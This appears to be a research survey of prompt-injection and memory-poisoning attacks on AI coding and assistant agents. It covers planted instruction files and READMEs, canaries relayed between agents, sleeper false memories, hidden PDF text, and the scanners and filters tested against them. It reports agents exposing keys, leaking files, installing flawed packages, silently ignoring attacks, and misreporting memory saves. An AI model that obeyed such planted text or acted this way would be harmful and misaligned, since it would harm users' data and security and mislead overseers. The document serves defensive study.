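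One instruction in AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md told the agent to add code that would expose the user's private login key. Claude Haiku 4.5 complied in eight trials and GPT-5.2 in three, while Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 never did. Another instruction, in a project preferences file, told the agent to install an outdated package with known security flaws. Haiku 4.5 complied every time, Opus 4.7 nine times and GPT-5.5 eight times. GPT-5.2 accepted the instruction as legitimate but never ran the installation. The two stronger models, Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, resisted the openly malicious instruction but usually carried out the one that looked like routine setup. The instructions were in different files, so wording alone may not explain the difference.

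An agent that refuses a planted instruction may still leave it in place, where a weaker model that opens the project later could obey it. In ten sequences of three sessions each, Opus 4.7 refused to expose the key every time, but the instruction was still in the file at the end of every sequence. GPT-5.2 had removed the instruction by the end of every sequence.

Files with subtler wording have so far had no clear effect. Santos de Moura, Güler and Noller (2026), in *Security Impact of Coding Agent's Memory Files*, wrote files that presented removing safety checks as good engineering, without mentioning security or attacks. They gave 36 programming tasks to Claude Code with Sonnet 5.5 and to OpenCode with Qwen 3.8 27B and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. The share of secure results changed by −8 to +6 percentage points, with no consistent direction. Each agent attempted each task only once per version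 of the file, so the study could have missed a modest effect.

The same experiment gives reason not to rely on an agent's own account of its work. Claude Code named the planted file in about two thirds of its final messages, but OpenCode mentioned it almost only in its reasoning, which a developer may never read. In 18 sessions the reasoning described the file as an attack, but the final message named the file in only four of them. Unlike NVIDIA, the researchers had not asked for concealment.

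### Recommended mitigations

NVIDIA recommends measures at several points in the chain:

- Pin dependencies to exact versions and scan packages before using them. Pinning keeps out a malicious update, but not a library that was malicious from the start, like the one in the test.
- Restrict which files agents can read and write, and protect AGENTS.md with tools that enforce its integrity. A limit on the agent alone would not have helped, because the library wrote the file.
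- Set alerts for unexpected file changes and for suspicious code such as time delays.
- Use security agents to audit pull requests written by AI before people review them.
- Test models with garak, NVIDIA's scanner for known weaknesses, and filter their inputs and outputs with its NeMo Guardrails software. Garak evaluates the model, so a good result would not show that a particular project's files are safe.

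For the AI Now Institute's *Exploit Brief*, researchers hijacked Claude Code and Codex through a third-party library that the agents were checking for flaws. Santos de Moura and colleagues advise developers to review instruction files as carefully as code and to run security tests on an agent's changes, so that they don't have to trust the agent's explanation. Underhill recommends isolating the stages of automated workflows so that they don't share a writable workspace.

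### Instructions planted in README files

An attacker doesn't need a special instruction file if the agent's job is to follow a document. When a user asks an agent to install some software, the agent looks for commands in the project's README and runs them. *You Told Me to Do It* (Kao, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured how often an attacker could exploit this to steal a private file.

The ReadSecBench benchmark uses 500 READMEs from public projects, 100 for each of five programming languages. It includes the harmless originals and versions with malicious instructions inserted into the setup or requirements sections. The attacks vary along three dimensions.

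| Dimension | Variants | Effect on leakage |
|---|---|---|
| Linguistic disguise | A direct command, a suggestion, a team request or a company policy | Direct commands worked best, and suggestions led to more refusals |
| Structural obfuscation | Text in the README itself, or in a file one to five links away | Leakage was highest at one or two links, then declined |
| Semantic abstraction | A system command, a task in an application, or a social action such as emailing a colleague | The first two worked about equally well, and the third much less often |

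The main tests used Anthropic's computer-use agent with Claude Sonnet 3.7, an early 2025 model that Anthropic has since replaced several times. Kao and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if the private file reached an outside server, which happened in up to 85% of runs. The breakdown by link depth and type of action is less certain because each combination had only seven trials. For example, uploads succeeded in six of seven trials when the instruction was in the README and in all seven when it was one link away.

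The researchers also gave 150 of the READMEs to agents built on Gemini, GPT-4o, gpt-oss-20b and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Depending on the model, the agents called a function that would have leaked data in 46% to 79% of cases. These rates are not comparable with the 85% because this test was a simulation and no file left the machine. In practice, a sandbox can also stop an attempted leak. OpenDevin, an open-source agent, found the private file and issued the command to send it, but its environment blocked outgoing traffic.

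Fifteen people at a European university each reviewed three READMEs, and none identified the planted instructions as suspicious. The researchers had asked them to improve the documents' clarity and had not mentioned security, so the result shows what a casual reader may overlook but doesn't measure how well a security reviewer would do.

Kao and colleagues then tried automated detectors and concluded that none was reliable without too many false alarms. One of the rule-based scanners in ProtectAI's LLM Guard collection flagged every poisoned README but also 70% of the harmless ones, because its default list of banned words included "test" and "hello". The collection's prompt-injection scanner flagged 30% of the poisoned READMEs and 30% of the harmless ones, so its results did not help tell them apart.

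Some language models did better than that conclusion suggests. When simply asked whether a README was safe, GPT-4o and o3 each flagged 90% of the poisoned files and none of the harmless ones. Other models did much worse, and Gemini 2.5 Flash caught none of the poisoned files. All the published rates are multiples of 10%, so the test sets may have been very small.

When the malicious instruction was in a linked file, even the better detectors missed most of the poisoned READMEs. GPT-4o flagged 30% of them and o3 flagged 10%. A scanner that reads only the README has little more than the link to judge. Kao and colleagues suggest limiting agents to one level of links, but their attacks worked at least as well from one link away as from the README itself. Like NVIDIA's AGENTS.md, the linked file reaches the agent after the task has started, so a scanner has to inspect it when the agent fetches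 it.

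## A PDF whose instruction passes from one agent to another

In most of the attacks described so far, the agent that read the poisoned document also acted on it. Developers can instead have one agent read documents and write notes, and a second agent act on the notes. The second agent never opens the document, so a scan of what it reads covers only the notes. *Kill-Chain Canaries* (Wang, 2026) measured how far a planted instruction travels through such a pair. The first version, from March 2026, reported 764 runs with text. An expanded version in April added PDFs and audio, for a total of 950 runs.

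### Following one canary through the logs

A canary is a unique, harmless string that a tester puts in a document to trace the string's path through the logs. Wang's canaries ended in eight random characters, which practically rules out a chance match. A logging program searched for the string in every tool result and in everything the agents passed to their tools.

In the PDF test, Agent A opened a PDF containing an instruction that included the canary. It wrote a summary of the PDF to a memory it shared with Agent B, which read the summary and sent a report. The table shows the canary's progress through Wang's four stages in runs without defences. In these runs, both agents used the same model and the instruction was in visible text at the end of the PDF.

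| Stage | What the log shows | DeepSeek Chat | GPT-4o-mini | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed | The canary is in the text that the PDF reader returned to Agent A | 3 of 3 runs | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Persisted | The canary is in what Agent A wrote to memory | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Relayed | Agent B read the canary from memory | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Executed | The canary is in the report that Agent B sent | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

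GPT-4o-mini and Claude Haiku would both have scored zero if Wang had recorded only the final action. But GPT-4o-mini had left the canary in the shared memory, and when Wang used DeepSeek as Agent B instead, DeepSeek sent the canary in all three runs.

A canary tracks only a string, so an agent could leave out the string but keep the instruction around it, and the summary would look clean in the log. An agent might also drop the string simply because summaries leave things out. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) tested canaries on web pages and found that ordinary text processing kept almost all of them. Extraction by a language model lost more, although each of the eight canaries in the published comparison still got through over 60% of the time. A tester could put a second canary in a harmless sentence of the same document. If only that one survived, the agent would probably have singled out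 the instruction.

The "executed" label can also be wrong. Wang applies it whenever the canary appears in an outgoing tool call, so an agent that quoted the canary while warning the right person would count as compromised. Wang acknowledges this but found no such case when checking 22 compromised text runs by hand.

### Results on the text channels

An entry channel is the route by which a document's content reaches the agent. Wang counts six. Four are text scenarios: a record planted in memory before the task starts, a poisoned tool result such as a web page, a web page that Agent A summarises for Agent B, and an instruction to request higher privileges before acting. The last is really a type of instruction, so six may overstate the number of channels. The other two are PDFs and audio. The spoken instructions had no effect, apparently because the models treated them as narration. The five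 defence conditions were no defence, each of three defences alone, and all three together.

This table gives the number of successful attacks without a defence on the text channels.

| Scenario | GPT-4o-mini | DeepSeek Chat | GPT-5-mini | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Record planted in memory | 12 of 12 | 0 of 24 | 0 of 36 | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Poisoned tool result | 8 of 8 | 8 of 8 | 0 of 36 | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
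| Web page relayed through memory | 8 of 8 | 8 of 8 | 3 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Request for higher privileges | 0 of 28 | 1 of 28 | 1 of 36 | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Reported overall rate | 53% | 25% | 3% | 0% | 0% |

GPT-4o-mini obeyed in every run of three scenarios and in no run of a fourth, so its overall rate of 53% depends on how many runs Wang gave each scenario. The 53% is based on 60 runs, but the rows for GPT-4o-mini add up to 28 of 56, or 50%. Wang attributes the low numbers in the privilege scenario to an openly hostile instruction and doesn't take them as evidence that the models resist this kind of attack.

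Neither Claude model carried out an attack in 164 runs. In the April abstract of *Kill-Chain Canaries*, Wang attributes all 164 results to filtering at the memory-write stage. The evidence for this filtering comes from the 40 runs with a relayed web page, where the canary never reached memory. The other scenarios did not depend on writing to memory, so Claude must have resisted them in some other way.

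A failed attack often produces no warning. *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026) found that Claude typically ignored a planted instruction without mentioning it and finished the user's task. *Where You Inject Matters* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, October 2026) examined instructions that GPT-5.4 read but did not carry out. The model ignored two thirds of them and openly rejected or flagged only a third. A user whose agent resists an attack may therefore never learn that the document was poisoned.

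DeepSeek's results differ most between channels. It would have scored perfectly in an evaluation that used only planted memory records and failed completely in one that used only tool results. Wang suggests that DeepSeek trusts stored memory less than live tool results. The relay runs don't fit that explanation well, because DeepSeek, as Agent B, also read the instruction from memory in those runs and obeyed it all eight times. The wording of the record, or the fact that another agent wrote it, may matter more than where it was stored.

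Newer models also respond differently to the same text depending on where it appears. Guo and colleagues kept the planted instruction identical and counted only runs in which the agent had read it. GPT-5.4 followed one instruction in 86% of runs when it was in a README, 30% in a data file and 19% in a code file. Other models had different weak points, so a team cannot assume that a channel that is safe for one model is safe for another.

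Wang's test was narrow. In every run, the task was to summarise a document and email the result. Wang also set the models to give nearly repeatable answers, so eight successes in eight runs are weaker evidence than successes on eight different tasks. The planted instructions were undisguised. Ye and colleagues had already found that most models resist plain commands, so Claude's zero is little evidence of how it would handle subtler ones. All five models were also fairly old by late 2026, and the GPT-4o-mini version dates from July 2024.

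### PDFs with visible and invisible instructions

Half of the PDF designs hid the instruction in one-point white text, which the PDF reader extracted along with the rest. DeepSeek carried out the instruction in all three runs with visible text and all three with white text. GPT-4o-mini carried it out in none of the visible-text runs and one of the white-text runs. In the nine PDF runs with Claude Haiku and Claude Sonnet, the canary never reached memory.

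Each combination of model and PDF had only three runs, so even three successes out of three are compatible with a true rate as low as 44%. Wang reports that invisible text worked as well as visible text or better, but "better" depends on a single GPT-4o-mini run. Wang attributes that run's result to text order, because the extraction software put the hidden instruction before the abstract. Guo and colleagues found the opposite effect of position on office-style tasks, where GPT-4o followed 51.2% of instructions at the end of a text and 39.5% of those at the start. The extra success in Wang's test may therefore be chance. DeepSeek's three white-text runs are stronger evidence for Wang's broader point that checking the visible page is not enough.

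GPT-5-mini did not call the PDF reader in any of its 18 runs, perhaps because it could not handle the tool's format, and it completed none of the tasks. Wang reports the failure and excludes the model from the rest of the PDF analysis. The model's attack success rate of zero does not show that it resisted the attack, because the instruction never reached it.

Wang nevertheless writes in the April abstract that "every model is fully exposed". Wang makes a similar mistake in the text results, reporting 100% exposure across "all 764 attacked runs" when only 508 were attacked and the other 256 were clean controls with no planted instruction. Testers have to measure exposure in each run, because agents do not always open the expected files. In Guo and colleagues' coding tasks, Gemini 3.1 Pro opened the README and TODO files in fewer than 5% of runs.

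### The same model as writer and as reader

Wang also paired different models, again with visible text in the PDF, no defence and three runs per pair.

| Agent A (reads the PDF, writes the memory) | Agent B (reads the memory, sends the report) | Canary reached memory | Agent B sent the canary |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| GPT-4o-mini | DeepSeek Chat | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
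| Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-4o-mini | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| DeepSeek Chat | GPT-4o-mini | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

As Agent A, Claude Haiku left the canary out of its summary. As Agent B, it received a summary that already contained the canary and passed the canary on in two of three runs. Wang suggests, as a hypothesis for larger tests, that Claude filters hostile text when it writes to memory but not when it reads what another agent wrote. One possible reason is that Agent A finds the instruction in a stranger's document, whereas Agent B finds it in notes from the agent it is supposed to work with. *The Dark Side of LLMs* (Lupinacci, Pironti and colleagues, 2025) found, in tests of 18 models from July 2025, that models which had resisted an instruction given directly carried it out when another agent passed it on.

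Wang's own text runs complicate this conclusion. Claude Haiku also read poisoned memory records there but obeyed none in 20 runs, so it does not simply trust whatever is in memory. DeepSeek likewise ignored records planted in advance but acted on records that an agent had written during the task. GPT-4o-mini did the reverse, obeying the planted record every time but not acting on its own summary of the visible-text PDF.

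Wording might explain some of this. Wang suspects that DeepSeek copied the instruction into memory word for word, while GPT-4o-mini paraphrased it and made it too weak for a second GPT-4o-mini to follow. But GPT-4o-mini's summaries still made DeepSeek, and usually Claude Haiku, send the canary. Haiku may have merely quoted the string in an otherwise proper report, since Wang checked only text runs by hand.

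Wang recommends that developers use a model that filters well wherever agents write to shared memory. This is easy to try, but on Wang's evidence it protects only the notes that this model writes. Wang also proposes storing with each record the agent that wrote it and its original source. Recording the source matters because a summary can hide it. *Utility Under Attack* (Karunanidhi, 2026) cites work by Louck showing that an attacker can get an agent to summarise untrusted text, which then appears to come from a trusted agent.

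### Defences that watched the wrong channel

Wang tested three lightweight defences. A memory filter searched for keywords in whatever an agent tried to save. A detector used a second language model to judge the agent's outgoing tool queries. The third, called spotlighting, put tags around tool results to mark them as outside material. None of the three scanned the text of a web page or PDF for instructions as it came in.

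On GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek, the attack success rate for poisoned tool results and relayed web pages stayed at 100% with each defence alone and with all three together. Wang blames a mismatch between where each defence looked and where the instruction arrived. The detector, for example, checked the agent's harmless request for a web page, but the instruction was in the reply. The detector also made no difference to the results on the PDFs.

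Mismatch is a weaker explanation for spotlighting because, by Wang's description, it tagged tool results, which is where the instruction arrived. The tags may have had little effect on the models, as one would expect from Ye and colleagues' work on role labels. GPT-4o-mini also completed fewer tasks with spotlighting (50%) than without it (63%). *Your Agent is More Brittle Than You Think* (2026) found that several defences made agents more likely to follow planted instructions, apparently by distracting them.

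The memory filter stopped the PDF attacks in all 12 runs that Wang reports. The useful evidence comes from DeepSeek, where the attack succeeded in all six runs without the filter and in none of the six with it. GPT-4o-mini seldom carried out the PDF instruction even without the filter. The filter worked because Agent B could receive the instruction only through a memory write, which the filter inspected.

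The same filter cannot catch a record planted in advance. Wang placed the record directly in the memory store before the session began, so there was no agent write for the filter to check. A real system would have the same gap if its memory already held poisoned records when the filter was installed, or if another program could write to the store. A poisoned tool result also gets past the filter, because an agent can act on it without saving anything.

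Relayed web pages pass through a memory write, but Wang reports that the filter failed on all of them. This conflicts with Wang's statement that the filter blocks attacks "across all evaluated injection surfaces". The filter's keywords may have matched the instruction in the PDF but not the one on the web page. If so, the filter's success depended on the instruction's wording as well as its own position.

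Better filters on what an agent writes to memory also have limits. Karunanidhi tested a four-stage screen that caught 83.2% of indirect prompt injections and flagged only 1.5% of harmless texts full of suspicious words, but it refused none of 360 false statements that contained no instruction. *MemPoison* (Gao, Xia and colleagues, 2026) tested filters on 1,227 cases. The filters greatly reduced attacks that relied on one openly harmful record. They often missed harm that was spread over several innocent-looking records or waited for a trigger in a later session, where a filter that judges each record as it arrives has little to detect.

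Teams that test a memory filter also need to know whether the write succeeded. Wang's "persisted" stage records an agent's attempt to save the canary, which a filter may then reject. *MemSecBench* (2026) checks each write by comparing the memory before and after. If a planted record was never saved, the benchmark skips the later stages and does not count the run as a successful defence.

Combining defences can help when they cover different routes of attack. *Beyond Single-Model Injection* (2026) tested 14 types of attack on a system of six agents, and four architectural changes together cut the attack success rate from 31.2% to 4.2%. Wang's combination of three defences failed because they all missed the same incoming text.

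### The double outcome and tracing a report to its source

GPT-4o-mini completed its assigned task while also obeying the record planted in memory. In the sequence Wang describes, it read the poisoned record at step one, sent the proper report to the supervisor at step two, and sent a second report containing the canary at step three. Anyone checking only that the supervisor had received the report would have recorded the run as a success. Ahmad, Krawiecka and colleagues (2026) regard such concealment from users as a critical and underexplored part of the threat.

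Wang tried to detect attacks early by measuring how far the wording of each step moved away from the user's task. Attacked and clean runs looked almost the same until the step that sent the malicious report, so an alarm based on this measure would have come too late. A classifier trained on the runs' behaviour also did no better than chance on scenarios it had not seen. The time available to respond varied, because GPT-4o-mini usually acted one step after reading the instruction, while DeepSeek sometimes finished the legitimate task first and acted up to 12 steps later. Counting outgoing reports may be more practical, since compromised GPT-4o-mini runs averaged 1.26 and clean runs 0.57. However, a malicious report sent in place of the proper one would not raise the count.

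After an attack, an investigator can work backwards from the report. Wang's tracing method compares the words in each outgoing tool call with all earlier tool results and memory contents. It links the call to an earlier text if they share at least three words or strings of four or more characters, or if the shared words make up at least 20% of the call's content. Wang applied the method to 22 compromised runs, and it reconstructed the attack's path correctly in all of them, with no false links. Those runs came from a subset of 192, and the text results include 49 successful attacks, so the method was not applied to every compromised run in the study. Plain instructions and distinctive canaries also made the matching easier than it would be with paraphrased text.

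The trace shows where a report's content came from, but not whether the report was malicious. In the double outcome, both reports lead back to the same memory record, because the agent also needed that record for its legitimate summary. *Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning* (Leong, 2026) found that across 13 models, between 24.7% and 57.6% of harmless runs also read from memory and then sent something, so an alarm based on that pattern would flag them too.

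Tracing also requires a complete log. Some agent programs add memories to the context automatically, without a tool call. When Leong tested such a setup with GPT-4.1, the tool log had no record of the memory being read in any of the 57 successful attacks, although developers can choose to log these reads too. An investigator can judge the action itself by comparing it with the user's request, as AlignmentCheck does. *ARGUS* (2026) also checks whether the action follows from harmless evidence. In the double outcome, the user's request explains the report to the supervisor but not the second report.

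## A document that plants a false memory for later use

Wang's agents passed an instruction along within a single task. Many assistants also store facts about their user in long-term memory and consult them in later sessions, so a document can influence conversations weeks after anyone last opened it. *Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues, 2026) calls this "sleeper memory poisoning" and measures it on six models that were current in May 2026.

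In one mild example, a user asks an assistant about a marketing page, and text planted in the page leads the assistant to save a note that the user prefers a certain brand of drinks, though the user never said so. When the user asks for shopping advice in a later session, the assistant finds the note and favours that brand in its suggestions. By then the page is no longer in the context, and the assistant is using its memory as the developers intended, to tailor its answers. A false note about where the user wants finished files uploaded could do more damage.

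### Three stages and a joint probability

The attack has to get through three stages, which Pulipaka and colleagues measure separately:

1. Memory written: the system saves a note with the same meaning as the attacker's false fact.
2. Memory retrieved: in a later session, the system puts that note into the model's context.
3. Behaviour changed: the assistant's answer or action reflects the note.

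Suppose, with invented numbers, that an assistant saves the false fact in 90 of 100 attempts. It retrieves 72 of those 90 notes later (80%), and 36 of those 72 change its behaviour (50%). The whole chain then succeeds in 36% of attempts, although no single stage has a rate below 50%. In symbols, with the vertical bar meaning "given":

P(whole chain) = P(written) × P(retrieved | written) × P(changed | written and retrieved) = 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.36

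Each rate after the first has to be measured only on cases that passed the previous stage. Otherwise, multiplying the rates can give a misleading result, because the notes that are easiest to plant may not be the ones agents act on most often. In the agent tests, notes meant to leak private data were among the hardest to plant, yet agents acted on them more often than on any other kind.

An attack can also succeed at the first two stages and fail at the third. In *An RL Framework for Persistent Memory Attacks on LLM Agents*, a Stanford course report, Arora and Menon trained an attacker that learned to get false notes stored and retrieved. The agent under attack could look up the true value with its tools, and it often gave the right answer despite seeing the false note.

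### How often assistants saved the false fact

Pulipaka and colleagues built 700 pairs, each matching a document with a false memory the attacker wants to plant. The documents came from 15 kinds of source, including news articles, court cases, patents, emails and program code. In 500 pairs, the false memory was conversational, such as an invented preference, belief or health condition. In the other 200, it concerned an agent's actions, such as where to send backups. Within each test, the attack reused the same text and changed only the false fact.

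The tests covered two memory systems. In the first, the assistant saves notes itself by calling a memory tool. In the second, a separate model called a memory manager selects what to keep from the user's question and the assistant's reply. The manager is not given the document, so the false fact can reach memory only if the assistant repeats it in the reply.

| Model | Own tool, conversation goals | Own tool, agent goals | Manager, conversation goals | Manager, agent goals |
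|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 99.8% | 91.5% | 75.0% | 46.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 99.4% | 97.0% | 80.4% | 61.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 96.2% | 88.5% | 86.4% | 82.5% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 95.0% | 81.0% | 78.8% | 65.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.6% | 67.0% | 54.2% | 59.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.2% | 6.5% | 13.6% | 5.5% |

The researchers had optimised the attack that produced these rates. With an earlier attack by Raghav and Choong, GPT-5.5 saved the false fact in 4.2% of the conversation cases, so a team that tested only that attack would have thought the model nearly immune.

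The rates also depend heavily on the program around the model. In a test with 100 pairs, Pulipaka and colleagues ran three of the models in each other's setups, swapping the standing instructions, the memory tool and the way documents appear in the context. GPT-5.5 saved the false fact 97% of the time in the GPT-style setup, 3% in the Claude-style one and 1% in the Gemini-style one. Claude's rates in the same setups were 77%, 36% and 9%. In the Claude-style setup, GPT-5.5 saved the false fact far less often than Claude, so the ranking in the table partly reflects differences between setups. The researchers reconstructed the setups, in part from leaked system prompts, and the real products may differ.

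The write rate also depends on the memory manager. On a sample of 70 documents, the rate across all six assistants was 24.3% with Claude Haiku 4.5 as the manager and 63.8% with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, which was the most permissive of the five managers compared and the one used in the main tests.

To check that the attack worked outside their simulation, the researchers took 25 cases per product that had succeeded in the laboratory and tried them on the public websites. ChatGPT and Claude each saved 24 of the false facts, Kimi 22 and Gemini 16. Because the cases were chosen from earlier successes, the results show that the attack can work on real products but don't estimate how often it would. Gemini sometimes reported saving a memory when no new entry was visible, so a tester has to check the memory store itself, as MemSecBench does.

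As in the earlier tests, most failed attempts gave the user no warning. When nothing reached memory, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 openly refused in fewer than 4% of runs and mostly answered the question in the rest. Claude openly refused in 42% of such runs with conversation goals and 61% with agent goals, often telling the user that the document contained an injection.

### What happened in the later session

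Pulipaka and colleagues used 400 of the goals, half of each type, for the later sessions. The conversations lasted three to six turns. The agents worked in a simulated workspace modelled on OpenClaw, an open-source assistant that can handle files and run commands. Half of the sessions were on a topic related to the false memory. The researchers put the false notes into the memory store themselves, because Claude had saved too few of the agent notes for a fair comparison between models.

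When another language model chose which notes were relevant, it retrieved the false one in at least 90% of related sessions and in fewer than 20% of unrelated ones. A simple similarity search was much less selective. It always returned the five notes closest to the user's request, from a store of 40 to 60, and in the agent tests these included the false note in 98% or 99% of unrelated sessions. Some systems, including ChatGPT according to the researchers, put every note into the context. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) explains that saving and retrieving notes freely helps agents with long tasks but also gives attackers more opportunities.

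The study's best-known result is that false memories led to the attacker's intended action in 60% to 89% of agent tests. Published versions differ on what this is a percentage of. The paper's abstract refers to successful retrievals, the abstract of *Hidden in Memory* on the ICML conference site refers to successful injections, and the paper's introduction presents the figure as a retrieval rate. The results table shows that each model's figure comes from 100 related agent sessions in which the false note was already available to the agent. Claude had the lowest rate at 60%, and Gemini had the highest at 89%. Over related and unrelated sessions together, the range is 33% to 53%. An agent also counted as compromised if it only attempted the action, or accepted it and asked for missing details.

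In related conversations, the share of sessions influenced by the false note ranged from 42% for GPT-5.4 to 85% for DeepSeek. A single mild hint was enough for a session to count as influenced. Pulipaka and colleagues report no control sessions without the note, so the assistant might have recommended a popular brand in some of the influenced sessions even without it.

To estimate success over the whole chain, they followed the notes that the attack had actually planted in five of the models. The next table covers related sessions in which a language model chose the notes to retrieve. Its first three columns of figures are for conversation goals.

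| Model | Written | Retrieved, if written | Changed, if retrieved | Whole chain, conversation | Whole chain, agent actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92.0% | 96.7% | 83.1% | 73.9% | 60.0% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 99.0% | 94.9% | 73.4% | 69.0% | 66.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 100.0% | 95.0% | 61.1% | 58.0% | 65.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72.0% | 87.5% | 82.5% | 52.0% | 3.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.0% | 95.7% | 45.6% | 41.0% | 63.0% |

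Claude's agent result shows why the stages have to be combined. Claude acted on the false note in 60% of related sessions when the researchers supplied it, but it saved the note in only three of 100 attempts. All three saved notes led to the attacker's action, so the full attack succeeded 3% of the time. In conversation, GPT-5.4 saved almost everything but was hard to influence, and it had the lowest overall rate.

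The range of 41.0% to 73.9% applies only when the user returns to the topic. In unrelated sessions, the chain succeeded in at most 1% of conversations and 5% of agent tests. If one later session in twenty touched on the topic, Gemini's 73.9% would fall to about 4% for a session picked at random. But the note stays in memory, so the attack could work in any later session. The test conversations may also fit the false notes better than real ones would, because the model that wrote the related conversations was given the false fact.

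### A language model that reads the document first

The best time to stop this attack is before the assistant reads the document. Pulipaka and colleagues tested a scanner that runs at that point, a language model used only to look for injected instructions in the raw text. The scanner is instructed to treat the text as untrusted and not to obey anything in it.

The scanner must flag text that tries to cancel the assistant's earlier instructions, imitates a message from the user or the developer, or falsely signals that the document has ended. It must also flag commands to reveal secrets, change memory or call tools, and passages that suddenly switch to giving the assistant orders. It must not flag ordinary prose, legal text, code, markup, marketing copy, data tables or dialogue in stories, unless they clearly try to take control of the assistant. In unclear cases, it should lean toward not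 flagging.

The scanner returns its answer as JSON, a structured format that other programs can read. The answer includes whether the scanner found an injection, the exact suspicious text, the phrases that begin and end it, and a confidence score. A program can use those two phrases to cut out the planted passage and pass on the rest of the document. If the scanner only reported that a document was poisoned, the user would have to discard the whole file.

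The researchers ran the scanner on five open-weight models. They used 900 documents, 200 of them in languages other than English, and planted text at random points. The ranges below cover the three document collections.

| Scanner model | Poisoned documents flagged | Planted passage located |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 26B | 99.9–100% | 95.5–98.5% |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 97.9–99.8% | 92.1–96.8% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 93.8–97.0% | 63.8–74.5% |
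| Gemma 4 E4B | 82.8–88.0% | 47.8–60.0% |
| Gemma 4 E2B | 67.5–85.5% | 34.2–47.0% |

None of the five flagged a harmless document. That is much better than most scanners did in the tests described earlier, but there are reasons to expect worse results in practice. All the planted text came from 20 fixed templates, ten aimed at memory and ten general, and nobody rewrote them to get past the scanner. Patents and court cases also seldom address an AI, so they are an easier test of false alarms than the many harmless pages about prompt injection that Google's web study found.

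The location figures also rest on a lenient standard. The researchers counted a passage as located when the beginning and end that the scanner returned were each more than half similar to the true ones, so deleting the returned passage could leave some of the attack behind or remove legitimate text. They did not measure how often an assistant saved the false fact from a document cleaned in this way.

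The rule about not flagging when unsure probably helps to explain the absence of false alarms. It can also make the scanner miss poisoned documents, an effect that was not measured separately, and a single missed document of this kind can affect many sessions. A team might reasonably prefer a stricter scanner for documents that can lead to a memory write than for those an assistant only summarises.

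### Defences in the prompt and adaptive attacks

The study's adaptive attacks targeted a different defence, warnings in the prompt. One warning, refined by automated search, was a standing instruction that told the assistant to save something only if the user's own typed message asked for it. With it in place, no model saved more than 6.2% of the false facts about conversation. Pulipaka and colleagues then let the attack adapt to the defended prompt. Kimi's rate rose from 6.2% to 64.6%, DeepSeek's from 0.4% to 25.2% and GPT-5.5's from 1.2% to 15.2%, while Claude and Gemini stayed at zero.

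When tags marked the document as untrusted, Kimi and GPT-5.5 saved the planted text less than 5% of the time even under the adapted attack, but DeepSeek still saved it 67.4% of the time. In a smaller test with the tags, Kimi's rate reached 61% when the planted text was elsewhere in the document. The scanner's near-perfect recall could fall in the same way.

The refined instruction did little harm to normal use, since assistants still saved almost everything that users directly asked them to remember. It also barred the assistant from mentioning an injection, so users would get no warning even when one worked.

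### Linking a memory to its source

If a security team scanned everything the assistant read on the day of the shopping session in the example, it would find no malicious document, because the assistant read none that day. The memory store holds only a short statement that the user prefers a brand of drinks. A scanner that looks for orders to the assistant is unlikely to flag this statement, because it looks just like a true preference. Like the summaries in Wang's shared memory, the note doesn't show where it came from. *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (2026) proposes that a trusted monitor record each note's true origin, and that the note's authority to trigger actions depend on that origin, no matter how often the note is reworded.

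It would help an investigator if each memory entry were linked to the session and document it came from, with a hash of the document and the result of any scan done at the time. The team could then retrieve the marketing page, scan it again with a better scanner, and search for other memory entries from the same page. Even without a scanner, the link can raise suspicion, because a statement about what the user likes ought to come from the user, and this one came from a company's web page.

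Tracing a memory entry back to the document takes an extra step when a separate memory manager writes the entry. The manager worked only from the user's question and the assistant's reply, so its own log would not identify the document. The entry has to reference the reply, and the record of that session has to show what the assistant had read before writing the reply.

Help Net Security's *OWASP Agent Memory Guard* (2026) describes an open-source program that screens every memory read and write, and uses hashes to detect outside changes to protected entries. A matching hash would show only that the drinks note had not changed since the assistant saved it, and the note was already false then. Pulipaka and colleagues did not systematically test whether users could catch such entries by reviewing the assistant's saved memories, or whether a record of sources would help to correct them. Proving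 that the note changed the shopping advice would still take a second run without it, as with the October invoice.

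## Scanning PDFs before their text is extracted

Pulipaka and colleagues' scanner was a language model that read every document as plain text. With a PDF, another program has to extract that text first, and the extracted text can differ from the page a person sees. Howard (2026), in *The Attack That Arrived as a Footnote*, gave Claude and Codex an algebra quiz with five numbered questions on the printed page and a sixth only in the file's text. Both assistants solved all six, and Claude noted on its answer sheet that the sixth question was missing from the page. Howard ran each assistant once per version of the quiz, so the result shows that assistants can act on text missing from the page, but not how often they do.

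### How a page and its text come apart

A PDF stores a page as a series of drawing commands. A command that draws a word gives a font, a position and some character codes, and the font supplies the shape to draw for each code. A program that extracts text ignores the shapes and usually looks up each code in a separate table of matching letters. Liu and Ming (2026) explain in *What Users See Is Not What Models Read* that this separation helps with search, copying and accessibility, and that the PDF standard does not require the displayed text and the extracted text to match.

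| Technique | What a person sees | What software may extract |
|---|---|---|
| Text placed off the page | Nothing | The full text |
| Text drawn invisibly or on a hidden layer | Nothing | The full text |
| White or tiny type | Nothing, or a faint line | The full text |
| Text underneath an image or shape | The image or shape | The full text |
| Altered fonts | Ordinary words | Different words |
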